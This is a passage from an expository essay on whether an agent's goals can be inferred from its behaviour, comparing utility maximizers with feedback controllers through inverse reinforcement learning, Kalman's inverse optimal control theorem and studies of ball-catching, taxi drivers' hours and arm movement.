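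A big mistake in the observer's model can cause a big error in the inferred rewards. Suppose someone fetches wood for a fire, and fetching it has a reward of −6. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.9 will conclude that the fire is worth at least 6.7 to them, while one who assumes that γ is 0.5 will conclude that it is worth at least 12. For small mistakes, the theorems again describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate also proved that a slight error in the recorded behaviour can lead to a large error in the rewards, but they concede that their proof shows this only for agents whose rewards are all very close to zero. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models did cause large errors, but more accurate models reduced them. This is mildly encouraging, since a roughly correct model may often be good enough in practice.

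### Preferences or irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed why an observer cannot simply infer the behavioural model from the data along with the rewards. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They suppose that the observer already knows what a human would do in every situation and only has to find the planner and reward function that produced this behaviour.

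Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Three pairs are especially cheap to construct:

- a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the human does;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the human does.

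More environments won't help, unlike in the case of the damp wood, because all three pairs fit the human's behaviour everywhere.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program for the true pair can generate the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, and each of the three pairs above needs only a few more lines. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.

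If a planner and a reward function fit the behaviour, the reversed planner and the negated reward function fit it too. In the heating example, rewards of −1.79, −1.10 and 0 with β = −1 predict exactly 60, 30 and 10 evenings. These values describe a person who hates warmth and tends to choose what they hate. IRL rules this out by requiring β to be positive, but the record of evenings doesn't justify that requirement.

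The argument also undermines the simplicity objection to Shah's utility function, which is the second pair on the list. That function doesn't need a separate entry for each situation, because a short program can work out what someone who values a degree at 50p would do and assign a utility of 1 to doing it. To exclude the function, an observer has to prefer short descriptions and also restrict what utilities can depend on, for example to temperature and money.

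These errors could cause anyone who acts on the person's behalf to do badly. For any policy a helper follows, some reward function compatible with the person's choices makes the policy's shortfall in reward at least half the largest possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pairs people would consider reasonable are more complex than the degenerate ones, and give reasons but no proof. A reasonable pair would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument also assumes a programming language that can express simple operations briefly. But the problem of opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture, and is serious by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which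 they can't get from behaviour alone. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

### Whether the controller model escapes

The controller model has the same problem, even though its observer doesn't have to assume that the agent is rational and can instead disturb a variable and see whether the agent resists. An experimenter learns much faster by disturbing things than by watching, but still learns only about behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including its response to every possible disturbance.

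A controller's behaviour can also be explained by more than one combination of goal and error. The leaky heater from the previous section behaves the same with a reference of 20 degrees and a leak as with a reference of 20.5 degrees and no leak, so the extra half a degree could be either a mistake or part of the goal. And because PCT allows references to move, it can fit any behaviour with a degenerate description in which the agent controls the position of its limbs and the reference for that position moves exactly as the limbs do. This description implies that the person who kept the knot over the dot was in fact trying to draw a kangaroo.

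Opposite goals are less of a problem for the controller model. Reversing the signs of the perception, the reference and the gain gives an output of −G(−r + p), which equals the original G(r − p). The new target, −20 on a reversed scale, is the same temperature. But the model rules out an opposite goal only because it defines the goal as the value towards which the loop drives the variable. It cannot represent an agent that wants to avoid 20 degrees but always ends up there because of faulty wiring. The definition assumes that the agent moves towards what it wants, as IRL does when it requires β to be positive.

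So the controller model relies on the same kind of assumption, which is implicit in the choice of variable and loop. Much of that choice is still testable. A proposed variable with a fixed reference and gain predicts how the agent will respond to new disturbances, and those predictions can be wrong, just as a simple reward function's predictions can be wrong at a new gas price. Evidence from inside the agent can test more of the choice, since the theorem is only about behaviour, and an engineer who opens the heater might find the leak.

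Disturbing an agent and measuring its response can't establish whether it wants the state it returns to. Suppose someone eats more whenever they fall below 90 kilograms, and says they want to weigh 75. An experimenter could measure how strongly they return to 90, but the measurements would be the same whether 90 is the goal and dieting is a mistake, or 75 is the goal and hunger gets in the way. Which one is the goal doesn't affect a forecast of their weight next year, but it matters a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to prescribe an appetite suppressant.

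## When a feedback controller is also a maximizer

Several utility functions can fit one record of behaviour, and so can several references for a feedback controller. A utility maximizer and a feedback controller can also fit the same record. For example, a thermostat can produce the same heating in all weathers as an agent that weighs comfort against fuel. But the two models predict different behaviour once someone alters the heater.

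### A thermostat with a utility function

When the unheated room would be at d degrees, a thermostat with gain G and reference r settles at a heat of

o = G(r − d)/(1 + G).

Now replace the thermostat with an agent that knows d, perhaps from a perfect forecast, and chooses the heat that minimizes

(r − p)² + c·o².

The first term is discomfort and the second is the cost of heating, with c setting the rate of exchange between them. (Minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing a utility with the opposite sign.) Substituting o + d for p and setting the derivative to zero gives −2(r − d − o) + 2co = 0, so

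o = (r − d)/(1 + c).

The two formulas are identical if c = 1/G. With r at 20, d at 9 and a gain of 10, the thermostat supplies 10 × 11/11 = 10 degrees of heat. With c at 0.1, the maximizer supplies 11/1.1, which is also 10. Both leave the room at 19 degrees. They would also match for any other d or r, so an observer could not distinguish them using any record of the weather, the heating and the temperature.

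The controller's gain is the inverse of the maximizer's penalty on effort, so a controller with low gain behaves like a maximizer with a high penalty on heating. If the room stays one degree below the target, the gap is an error for the thermostat, but for the maximizer it is a sensible tradeoff between warmth and effort.

### Changing what the heater does

Suppose furniture in front of the radiator halves its effect, so that p = o/2 + d. The thermostat's rule is unchanged, and solving the equations again gives o = 110/6, or 18.3. A maximizer whose model includes the furniture minimizes (11 − o/2)² + 0.1o² and chooses 11/0.7, or 15.7. It heats less than the thermostat, and leaves the room colder, because each unit of heat now raises the temperature by only half a degree.

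Now suppose the furniture is gone and the heater is a heat pump that can also cool. Swapping its wires reverses the effect of its output, so p = d − o. The 10 units that used to warm the room now cool it to −1 degrees, and the thermostat's error rises from 1 degree to 21. The thermostat keeps raising the output, which cools the room further, until the pump reaches its limit. The maximizer instead changes its output to −10 and keeps the room at 19 degrees.

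| Agent | Normal heater | Effect halved | Effect reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller with a gain of 10 | 10 (room at 19°) | 18.3 (18.2°) | runs away |
| Maximizer that knows about the change | 10 (19°) | 15.7 (16.9°) | −10 (19°) |
| Maximizer that relies on a forecast and doesn't know | 10 (19°) | 10 (14°) | 10 (−1°) |

An observer could still fit the wrong model to either agent. If each unit of output moves the temperature by F degrees, the two formulas agree only when c = F/G. An observer who modeled the thermostat as a maximizer would therefore have to conclude that its penalty on heating, c, halved from 0.1 to 0.05 when the furniture arrived. Modeling the maximizer as a thermostat would require its gain, G, to fall from 10 to 5.

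The last agent in the table fails because it never looks at a thermometer. Suppose it does look, and uses the reading to estimate d, but still believes that each unit of heat adds one degree. Its estimate is p − o. Putting this into its own formula gives

(1 + c)o = r − (p − o), so o = (r − p)/c.

That is the thermostat's rule, o = G(r − p), with a gain of 1/c, and it holds whatever the heater's actual effect. With the furniture in place, this agent also settles at 18.3 units of heat, and it estimates that the unheated room would be at −0.2 degrees instead of 9. With the wires swapped, it also runs away. A simple feedback controller therefore behaves exactly like a maximizer that never revises its estimate of what its actions do and attributes every unexpected temperature to the weather.

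Halving the effect doesn't separate every controller from every maximizer. With the furniture in place, an integrating thermostat and a maximizer that gets its heat free would both settle at 22 units. Swapping the wires would separate these two, but recovering from the swap shows only that an agent can correct for a change in what its actions do, which doesn't require a utility function. Marken and Powers's tracking model also recovered from a reversed handle once they gave it a second loop to detect the runaway.

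### Kalman's theorem

The examples so far compare states of rest, but most controllers act on things that keep moving. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba asked which criteria a given policy optimizes, and answered the question in some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* gave the answer that control engineers still build on.

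Kalman considered linear systems and quadratic costs. The simplest case has one variable, x, the deviation from a target. It changes at the rate

x′ = ax + u,

where u is the control. If a is positive, the deviation grows by itself, as the lean of a stick balanced on a fingertip does. The controller applies u = −kx, so x′ = (a − k)x, and the deviation dies away if k is greater than a. Is there a cost of the form

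∫ (qx² + u²) dt,

with q at least zero, for which this is the best possible control? Here q is the price of error relative to effort.

Write the lowest possible future cost from x as Px². At each moment, an optimal agent chooses u to minimize the present cost plus the rate at which the future cost changes:

qx² + u² + 2Px(ax + u).

The minimum is at u = −Px, so the gain k equals P. The minimum must also be zero, because a cost paid now is a cost that no longer lies ahead. Substituting k for P gives

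q = k² − 2ak.

With a = 1, a gain of 3 is optimal for q = 3. A gain of 1.5 also stabilizes the system, but its q would be −0.75, which would mean that the agent liked error. One can see what is wrong with it by adding up the squared error and the squared effort from a starting deviation of 1:

| Gain | Total squared error | Total squared effort | Implied q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.25 | −0.75 |
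| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

With a gain of 1.5, the controller uses as much effort as with a gain of 3, because it pushes so weakly that it has to push for much longer. It also leaves four times the error. Nobody who minded error or effort would choose this gain, however they weighted the two.

Kalman's theorem extends this test to systems with any number of variables and one control. It uses the return difference, which is 1 plus the loop gain. In the heated room this was the factor 1 + G, by which feedback shrinks the effect of a disturbance. In a moving system it depends on how fast the disturbance swings back and forth, and it is a complex number, because the response can lag behind. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when the magnitude of its return difference is at least 1 at every frequency. For the single variable, the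 squared magnitude at frequency ω is

(ω² + (k − a)²) / (ω² + a²),

which is at least 1 when k² − 2ak is at least zero, as before. For very slow disturbances, the magnitude is 2 at a gain of 3 but only 0.5 at a gain of 1.5.

The theorem needs a technical condition for borderline cases such as the gain of 2. There the objective puts no weight on error, so doing nothing and letting x grow would minimize it. The gain of 2 is the best choice only among controls that stabilize the system. *The Inverse Problem of Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (Huang, Zhang and Zhu, 2022) states the extra condition in a general form. It extends Kalman's test to several controllers that share one system, where each control law must be the best reply to the others, and gives an example that passes the frequency test but fails the extra condition.

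Many workable controllers fail Kalman's test. One example is a controller that pushes a cart with some friction back towards a mark in proportion to its distance from the mark, ignoring its speed. This is stable at any positive gain k. The cost it implies is k² times the squared distance, minus 2k times the squared speed, plus the squared effort, so it rewards going fast. The return difference falls below 1 for all fast enough disturbances, so no gain makes this controller optimal for an acceptable quadratic cost.

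The result depends on which costs one accepts. If the cost may include a product of the deviation x and the control u, every stabilizing gain k is optimal for the cost (u + kx)², which is zero for an agent that follows the rule u = −kx and positive for any other. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot works the same way. According to Technion lecture notes for engineering students, every controller is optimal for some cost, but not every optimal controller makes sense. Kalman's theorem avoids this triviality by excluding costs that merely restate the rule.

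### How much of the cost an observer can recover

A control law that passes the test usually fits a whole family of costs. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, reports an example by a researcher named Suga, in which the control directly sets an object's acceleration. For any number m, the cost

position² + m × position × velocity + velocity² + effort²

leads to the same control law. The reason is that position times velocity is half the rate at which the squared position changes. Added up over time, the middle term depends only on where the object starts and finishes, and every law that brings it to rest at the target gives the same total. Yokoyama considered Suga's examples unrealistic, because many of the costs are negative in some states. But if m is between −2 and 2, the cost is never negative, and the ambiguity remains.

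*Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) shows that the problem is general for agents that act indefinitely. In the paper's example, time moves in steps, the control changes an object's speed, and the speed then changes its position. One cost penalizes the present position. Another puts nine tenths of that weight on the present position and one tenth on the position one step later. Both lead to the same control, because over a long run each position receives its full weight across two steps. This is the potential shaping of the previous section, written in control engineers' notation. In 1973, Jameson and Kreindler published conditions that link a control law to its possible costs. Zhang and Ringh give a necessary and sufficient condition for the cost to be ambiguous in their setting.

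A known deadline makes an agent's goals easier to infer, because the agent changes its gain as time runs out, and the pattern of change carries information that a constant gain doesn't. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to recover the relative penalties an agent places on using several controls. Suppose a room has two heaters and the observer knows the penalty on discomfort, both along the way and at the deadline. The observer can recover the penalties on using the heaters uniquely unless one heater's gains are a fixed multiple of the other's throughout. If the observer knows none of the penalties, their overall scale can't be recovered, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's behavior.

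These results set the target at zero, which assumes that the observer already knows what the agent is aiming for. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* and recover the target along with the weights on error and effort. They assume that the observer has records from varied starting points and knows how the system responds and how many steps the agent plans for, which must be at least twice the number of variables. Under these and some milder conditions, the data determine the weights up to a common scale, and the target except for any part to which the agent gives no weight.

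For example, if an agent is penalised for errors in temperature but not in humidity, it would behave the same whether its target humidity were 40 or 70 per cent. The undetermined part of the target can also be a combination of variables. If vehicles are penalised only for errors in their distances from one another, the formation has a definite target shape, but its target location could be anywhere. For the variables that are penalised, inverse optimal control recovers a reference value, which is also what a control theorist would look for.

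### Predicting without knowing the cost

An observer who can't identify the cost may still predict the agent's actions. In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) studied agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take only the first step, and then plan again. With quadratic costs, the first action is a constant plus a weighted sum of the state variables, so m(n + 1) numbers describe the policy for n variables and m controls. An observer can't determine a cost with more unknowns than that, however long they watch. They also can't determine one with more unknowns than m times the number of observations.

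With one temperature and one heater, the limit is two. Those two numbers are the slope and intercept of the line through the readings, from which the observer estimated a thermostat's gain and reference. A third unknown spoils the estimate. Suppose someone likes 21 degrees and pays a flat price of 2 for each unit of heat, on top of the earlier cost of 0.1o². They minimize

(21 − p)² + 0.1o² + 2o,

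and choose o = (20 − d)/1.1, exactly as if they liked 20 degrees and paid no flat price. The furniture would tell the two apart. With the heater's effect halved and d at 9, the person who likes 21 degrees chooses 14.3 units of heat and the person who likes 20 chooses 15.7.

If only the state changes, the ambiguity is often harmless. Jin and colleagues proved that all cost functions that fit the observed actions predict the same action anywhere in the affine hull of the observed states. For two states, the affine hull is the infinite straight line through them, and for three states not on a line, it is a plane. Suppose an agent heats two rooms, and an observer has seen it act when they were at 20 and 18 degrees and when they were at 18 and 16. The observer can then predict its action at 10 and 8 degrees, even though that is far from the recorded states. But the observer can't be sure what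 the agent will do when both rooms are at 20, because the second room was 2 degrees cooler in every recorded state. The prediction error grows at most in proportion to the distance from the line. This guarantee holds only if the observations are exact and the agent keeps planning the same number of steps ahead.

Jin and colleagues also simulated what happens when the planning changes. They recorded eight actions of an agent that looked 10 steps ahead, and inferred its cost. Then they predicted its actions in 1,000 new states when it looked only 4 or 2 steps ahead, and compared this with simply fitting a feedback rule to the eight actions:

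| Method | Mean error, 4 steps ahead | Mean error, 2 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred cost, optimized again | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Fitted feedback rule | 0.70 | 1.86 |

The inferred cost wasn't the true one. The limit above allows two unknowns for a system with two variables and one control when the cost has no linear terms. The true cost had three unknowns, so inference couldn't be relied on to recover it. The inferred cost still predicted much better than the feedback rule, and random errors in the recorded actions hardly affected the comparison.

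This is good evidence that a cost function is worth inferring when the agent replans, but it doesn't show that any particular agent does. If Jin and colleagues had simulated a controller with a fixed gain, the fitted rule would have been right at every horizon, because a fixed gain doesn't depend on the horizon.

When the system changes, a maximizer keeps its cost function, while a controller keeps its gain. In the single-variable system with a = 1, a gain of 3 was optimal for q = 3. If a rises to 2, so that the deviation grows faster by itself, a maximizer that still gives deviation a weight of q = 3 will raise its gain to 2 + √7, or about 4.6, while a controller will keep its gain of 3. The deviation still dies away under the controller, but the implied q is now 9 − 12 = −3, so the controller is no longer optimal for any acceptable cost function. At a = 4, it would fail to stop the deviation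 from growing. Whether a controller is also a maximizer therefore depends on both the controller and its surroundings.

Both models can represent the gain of 3. Inferring a price requires a correct account of how actions affect the world, but measuring a gain doesn't. After a change, the observer should expect the same price and a new gain under the maximizer model, but the same gain under the feedback controller model, which has no price.

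### Controllers that contain a model

Two well-known theorems are often taken to mean that any good controller must contain a model of its environment. If that reading is right, even a thermostat would contain some of the knowledge that distinguishes a maximizer from a feedback controller.

In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems. It assumes that the disturbance follows a known type of pattern, such as a constant, a steady rise or a regular wave. If a controller eliminates the error completely in the long run, and still does so after small changes in the system it controls, then it must act on the error and contain a component that could generate the disturbance's pattern by itself.

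For a constant disturbance, that component is an integrator, which holds its value when its input is zero. One integrator isn't enough when the weather changes steadily. If the output changes by 10 degrees an hour for each degree of error and the weather warms by 1 degree an hour, the room will stay a tenth of a degree too warm. Removing that error takes a second integrator. If the weather swings 5 degrees either way each day, the room will swing by about 0.13 degrees with the integrating thermostat. Only a component that oscillates once a day can remove that swing entirely.

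So the model in this theorem describes how the disturbance changes over time. It doesn't include the guests, the windows or the furniture. A controller that tolerates a small error, like the thermostat with a gain of 99, doesn't need this model.

The good regulator theorem is narrower than its title suggests. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates. As *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains, the set-up has just three random variables. The regulator receives an input from the system and takes an action, which together with the system produces an outcome. Success means minimizing the outcome's entropy, a measure of its unpredictability.

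Suppose the unheated room may be at 5, 10 or 15 degrees. A regulator that detects this temperature and adds 15, 10 or 5 degrees respectively keeps the room at 20, so the outcome is completely predictable. A regulator that adds 35, 30 or 25 degrees keeps the room at 40, which is just as predictable, because entropy doesn't depend on what the final temperature is. The requirement of simplicity rules out needless variety, such as choosing at random between a gas fire and an electric one that give the same heat. The regulator's action is then a fixed function of the weather, and this function is the "model". *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* criticizes the 1970 paper for making misleading claims and not clearly stating what it shows.

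The regulator in this set-up is more like the heater that calculates from a forecast than like a thermostat, which senses only the outcome. Commenters on the *straightforward explanation* disagreed about whether the theorem could cover a closed loop, for instance by chaining copies of the set-up through time to allow for the delay before an action takes effect. The thermostat does fit the conclusion in one sense, because once it settles, its heating is a fixed function of the weather. But it contains no table that lists the heat for each outdoor temperature.

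Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, accept that researchers have built many systems that do a task without any apparent model. They prove a different theorem: whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having a model, though in some cases that model is trivial. The thermostat's supposed belief about the weather, p − o, is a similar interpretation. It is accurate while each unit of heat adds one degree, but it is off by 9 degrees once the furniture halves that effect.

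None of these models is enough to make a controller replan. A thermostat with a built-in daily rhythm would perfectly cancel the effect of the daily swing in outdoor temperature, but if someone swapped the heat pump's wires, it would still push the room further and further from the target temperature. To recover, it would need to detect that its output now had the opposite effect.

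## Where the two models disagree about people

Unlike simple feedback controllers, maximizers replan when conditions change, so people's responses to such changes should help show which model describes them better. Researchers have compared the models in studies of how people catch a ball, decide when to end a taxi shift and move an arm.

### Catching a ball

A baseball outfielder starts running soon after the ball leaves the bat and usually gets to where it comes down. One explanation is that the outfielder predicts the landing point. *Embodied Heuristics* points out that this would require the ball's initial angle and speed, its mass, air friction and gravity, even ignoring wind and spin. The other explanation is that the outfielder controls something visible.

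In 1968, the physicist Seville Chapman found a suitable variable. Suppose a ball starts at eye height, flies towards the fielder at a constant horizontal speed u, and comes back to eye height after T seconds. Without air resistance, its height at time t is (g/2)·t·(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the fielder is standing where it will land, its horizontal distance is u(T − t). The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the height divided by the distance, which is

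gt/(2u).

This grows at a steady rate. For a ball that travels 15 metres in 3 seconds, the tangent depends on where the fielder stands:

| Fielder's position | Tangent after 1 second | Tangent after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres too close | 1.40 | 4.91 |
| At the landing point | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 3 metres too far back | 0.75 | 1.23 |

A fielder who sees the tangent speeding up should back away, and one who sees it slowing down should run forwards. This is a feedback loop in which the perception is the ball's optical acceleration and the reference is zero. The fielder doesn't need to know anything about gravity or the ball's speed.

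Researchers have proposed two main alternatives. One is that fielders run so that the ball's image climbs in a straight line, which couples its vertical and sideways movement. The other, which Marken favours, is that they control optical velocity, holding the speed of the image near a particular value instead of accepting any steady speed. Marken's demonstration program, *Comparison of Baseball Catching Models*, simulates fielders that control either acceleration or velocity, and the acceleration model misses many balls that the velocity model catches. This counts against that acceleration model but doesn't show what people do.

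An ordinary fly ball is a poor test of which variable a person controls, because the candidates all stay close to their reference values during a successful run. In *Chasin' choppers* (2013), Shaffer, Marken and colleagues had people chase toy helicopters, whose unpredictable turns disturb the variables differently, and recorded the positions of pursuer and helicopter. The results ruled out optical acceleration but left two candidates. A model that controlled optical velocity came closest to the paths people ran, while a model based on a series of straight optical lines came closest to the path of the helicopter's image. The second model's good fit is less surprising because it can start a new line after a sharp turn.

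Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) asked in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* whether a fielder who follows none of these rules might still appear to follow them. Their simulated fielder has a model of the ball's flight and a cost function that penalizes missing the ball, uncertainty about where it is, and effort. It plans a whole sequence of movements, makes the first one, then looks again and replans. Its top speed is based on Usain Bolt's sprints. It runs more slowly backwards than forwards and sees the ball less precisely when the ball is away from the centre of its gaze.

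In one simulation by Belousov and colleagues, the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the fielder started about 6 metres from the landing point, as in an earlier experiment with people. The simulated fielder watched the ball throughout and ran along a curve, as people do. The tangent rose steadily, the ball's bearing stayed constant to within 5 degrees, and its image followed a nearly straight line. The published rules held about as precisely as they had for people, even with all the distances doubled.

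This happens if the fielder can get to the ball in time while watching it and has a reaction delay that is short compared with the flight. An outfielder with 3 seconds to reach the ball and a delay of about 200 milliseconds usually meets both conditions. But if the ball goes overhead and running backwards would be too slow, the simulated fielder turns away, sprints, and then turns round to find the ball. None of the rules describes that run, even after the fielder looks back. Belousov and colleagues also varied the reaction delay and how reliable the fielder's predictions were. With a long delay and reliable predictions, the fielder ran to the predicted landing point. With unreliable predictions, it turned to look several times, and it missed the ball if the delay was also long.

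A film of an ordinary catch doesn't show whether the fielder is planning or controlling an optical variable. A ball hit over the fielder's head is more informative, because a fielder who has turned away from the ball has no image to control. Belousov and colleagues quote a physicist's observation that the best outfielders can turn their backs, run to the landing point and wait there. These players must have some estimate of where the ball is going, though the simulation doesn't show that they get it by minimizing a cost function.

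### Taxi drivers' hours

Suppose a taxi driver acts as a feedback controller with a target of 300 dollars a day, and stops work on reaching it. At 30 dollars an hour this takes 10 hours, and at 40 dollars it takes 7.5. Economists describe this response with an elasticity, the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1 per cent. For this driver it is −1. A standard utility maximizer should have a positive elasticity, because stopping early gives up more income on a good day, and one good day barely changes lifetime wealth.

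In 1997, Colin Camerer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of New York taxi drivers' hours with respect to their hourly earnings. It was negative, and close to −1 among inexperienced drivers. They concluded that drivers work towards a daily income target. Errors in recorded hours can make such estimates too negative, because hourly earnings are calculated by dividing income by hours. If someone earns 300 dollars in 10 hours but is recorded as working 12, they will seem to have worked longer at a lower rate. To address this, Camerer and colleagues used other drivers' earnings on the same day as an instrument.

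*Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2015) repeated and extended the analysis with every trip in every New York taxi from 2009 to 2013. As the maximizer model predicts, drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they could have expected it. Farber's earlier paper, *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, had allowed for a target and found that a driver's target would have to vary a lot from day to day. Most shifts also ended before the driver reached it, so reaching the target can't be the usual reason for stopping.

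A third model, reference-dependent utility, combines the two by giving a maximizer a reference point. Suppose each dollar is worth 2 units of utility until the driver has earned 300 dollars and 1 unit after that. After h hours of driving, the effort of continuing is 6h units an hour. The driver stops when another hour isn't worth the effort. In the table, the standard maximizer faces the same effort but values every dollar at 2 units.

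| Earnings per hour | Hours, standard maximizer | Hours, fixed income target | Hours, reference-dependent maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | 8 | 12.5 | 8 |
| $30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $40 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| $48 | 16 | 6.25 | 8 |

The reference-dependent driver stops at exactly 300 dollars, like a controller, when the wage is between 30 and about 42 dollars an hour. They stop short of 300 dollars when the wage is lower and work past it when the wage is higher. The same person can therefore have a positive or a negative elasticity, depending on which days the economist observes.

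The reference point may also depend on what drivers expect. Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, give drivers targets for both hours and income, based on rational expectations. If a driver knows that Fridays are busy, Friday's income target is higher and they have no reason to go home early. If a Friday is unexpectedly good, they reach the income target before the hours target, which gives them a reason to go home early.

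Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, let the target change during the shift. They found that drivers who had earned more so far were more inclined to stop, but that the effect of earnings faded over time. They explain this with a reference point that adjusts to surprises after a lag. Suppose the reference closes half of any gap every two hours. A $60 windfall from eight hours ago has raised the reference by about $56, so it barely affects the decision to stop. If the same windfall came an hour ago, the driver is still about $42 ahead of the reference. This could reconcile the earlier results, since a driver can respond to a generally good day as a maximizer would and still go home early after a late surprise.

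Thakral and Tô's model ties the reference to earnings, so it is easier to test than one in which the reference can move freely. But selection can produce a similar pattern even if drivers have no target. Suppose half the drivers are tired and half are fresh. On a slow morning the tired ones go home, but on a busy morning everyone stays. By the afternoon, the low earners still working are all fresh, while the high earners include many tired drivers, who soon stop. High earnings then seem to cause drivers to stop, and under some conditions recent earnings will seem to matter more than earlier ones.

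An observer has better evidence if they can measure the reference separately from the working hours it is meant to explain. Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, asked 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya how much cash they needed, and found that many used the day's need as their income target. They suggest that drivers set themselves this rule because the work is so tiring that they are tempted to quit early. On this account, the driver controls income during the day but has adopted the target for a reason consistent with utility maximization.

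### Moving an arm

Taxi drivers choose their hours once a day, but a moving arm needs correction many times a second. Everyone agrees that people use feedback to make these corrections, so the disagreement is about which errors people correct and why.

The neuroscientist Emanuel Todorov and the computer scientist Michael Jordan proposed optimal feedback control in 2002. In their theory, people use feedback in whatever way achieves the task at the lowest expected cost, so they correct only those errors that affect the task. Suppose two fingers press on a scale and the total force should be 10 newtons. If the forces are f₁ and f₂ and the corrections are u₁ and u₂, the person minimizes

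(f₁ + f₂ + u₁ + u₂ − 10)² + c(u₁² + u₂²),

where c is the cost of correcting. The best correction for each finger is −(f₁ + f₂ − 10)/(2 + c). With forces of 6 and 5, and c at 0.1, both fingers ease off by about 0.48 newtons. With forces of 6 and 4, neither finger changes, because the total is already right. Two separate controllers, each with a reference of 5, would have corrected both fingers. People who follow the optimal rule should therefore vary more in how they share the force than in the total.

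This pattern would count against a separate fixed target for each finger, but PCT doesn't require one. A single loop could perceive the total force, with a reference of 10, and send equal corrections to both fingers, leaving the difference between 6 and 4 uncorrected. The test for the controlled variable would identify the total, and with a suitable gain the loop would make exactly the same corrections as the maximizer.

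Optimal feedback control also offers an explanation for why people control that variable and why they share the work as they do. Larger forces are less steady. If the random error is a tenth of the force, one finger pressing with 10 newtons has a typical error of 1 newton, while two fingers pressing with 5 newtons each have a combined error of about 0.7 newtons. The theory predicts that if someone doubles the penalty on one finger's corrections, the other finger should do two thirds of the correcting. A loop with fixed connections would keep splitting the correction equally, so PCT needs another process, perhaps a higher loop or learning, to explain any change.

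Referent-control theories put the goal closer to the muscles. According to the equilibrium-point hypothesis, the brain helps to set a threshold length for each muscle, and nerve cells activate the muscle by reflex when it exceeds this length. The brain moves the arm by shifting the thresholds, much as PCT's higher loops change the references of lower ones. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) compares this with accounts of optimal control in which the brain uses an inverse model to find the commands that will achieve a goal. A referent-control theory needs no inverse model, because the reflex produces the force.

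Parr and colleagues consider most of these theories largely compatible, though they note that other researchers dispute this for PCT and active inference, the theory Parr and colleagues favor. Even similar theories can differ on which part of a loop has changed. After a stroke, some people have stiff muscles and exaggerated reflexes. Parr and colleagues attribute such reflexes to too high a gain, caused by a reduction in the brain signals that normally hold the reflex back. Equilibrium-point theorists attribute the stiffness to a lower threshold, which shortens the muscle's resting length. In principle, plotting muscle activity against muscle length could distinguish the two explanations, as plotting heat against temperature did for the thermostat.

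Engineers began trying to infer what human operators optimize soon after Kalman published the theorem on optimal control laws. In their NASA report *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) took published models of people steering machines and calculated which quadratic costs those models would minimize. The results were inconclusive. Some of the models didn't suit the theory, but some trends were consistent with the idea that people optimize.

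Obermayer and Muckler also describe a 1960 study by Leonard, who varied the parameters of models fitted to human operators to see whether other values would track a target more accurately. Most operators were already close to the best possible score. The exception was the pilot of a simulated F-80 jet, who deliberately controlled the ailerons loosely and concentrated on the aircraft's pitch. An observer who assumed that the goal was to minimize aileron error would have wrongly concluded that the pilot lacked skill.

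Recent methods try to separate costs from noise, which can have the same effect on average behaviour. Suppose someone reaches for a point 10 centimetres away. They aim to move u centimetres, with a random error whose standard deviation is σu, and the cost of effort is cu². The expected cost is

(10 − u)² + σ²u² + cu²,

and the best choice is u = 10/(1 + c + σ²). If the person reaches 9.6 centimetres on average, c + σ² must be about 0.04, but the average can't show how much of this is effort and how much is noise. The spread can. With c at zero and σ at 0.2, the standard deviation of the reach is 1.9 centimetres, and with c at 0.03 and σ at 0.1 it is half that. (A controller with a reference of 9.6 centimetres would have the same average too.)

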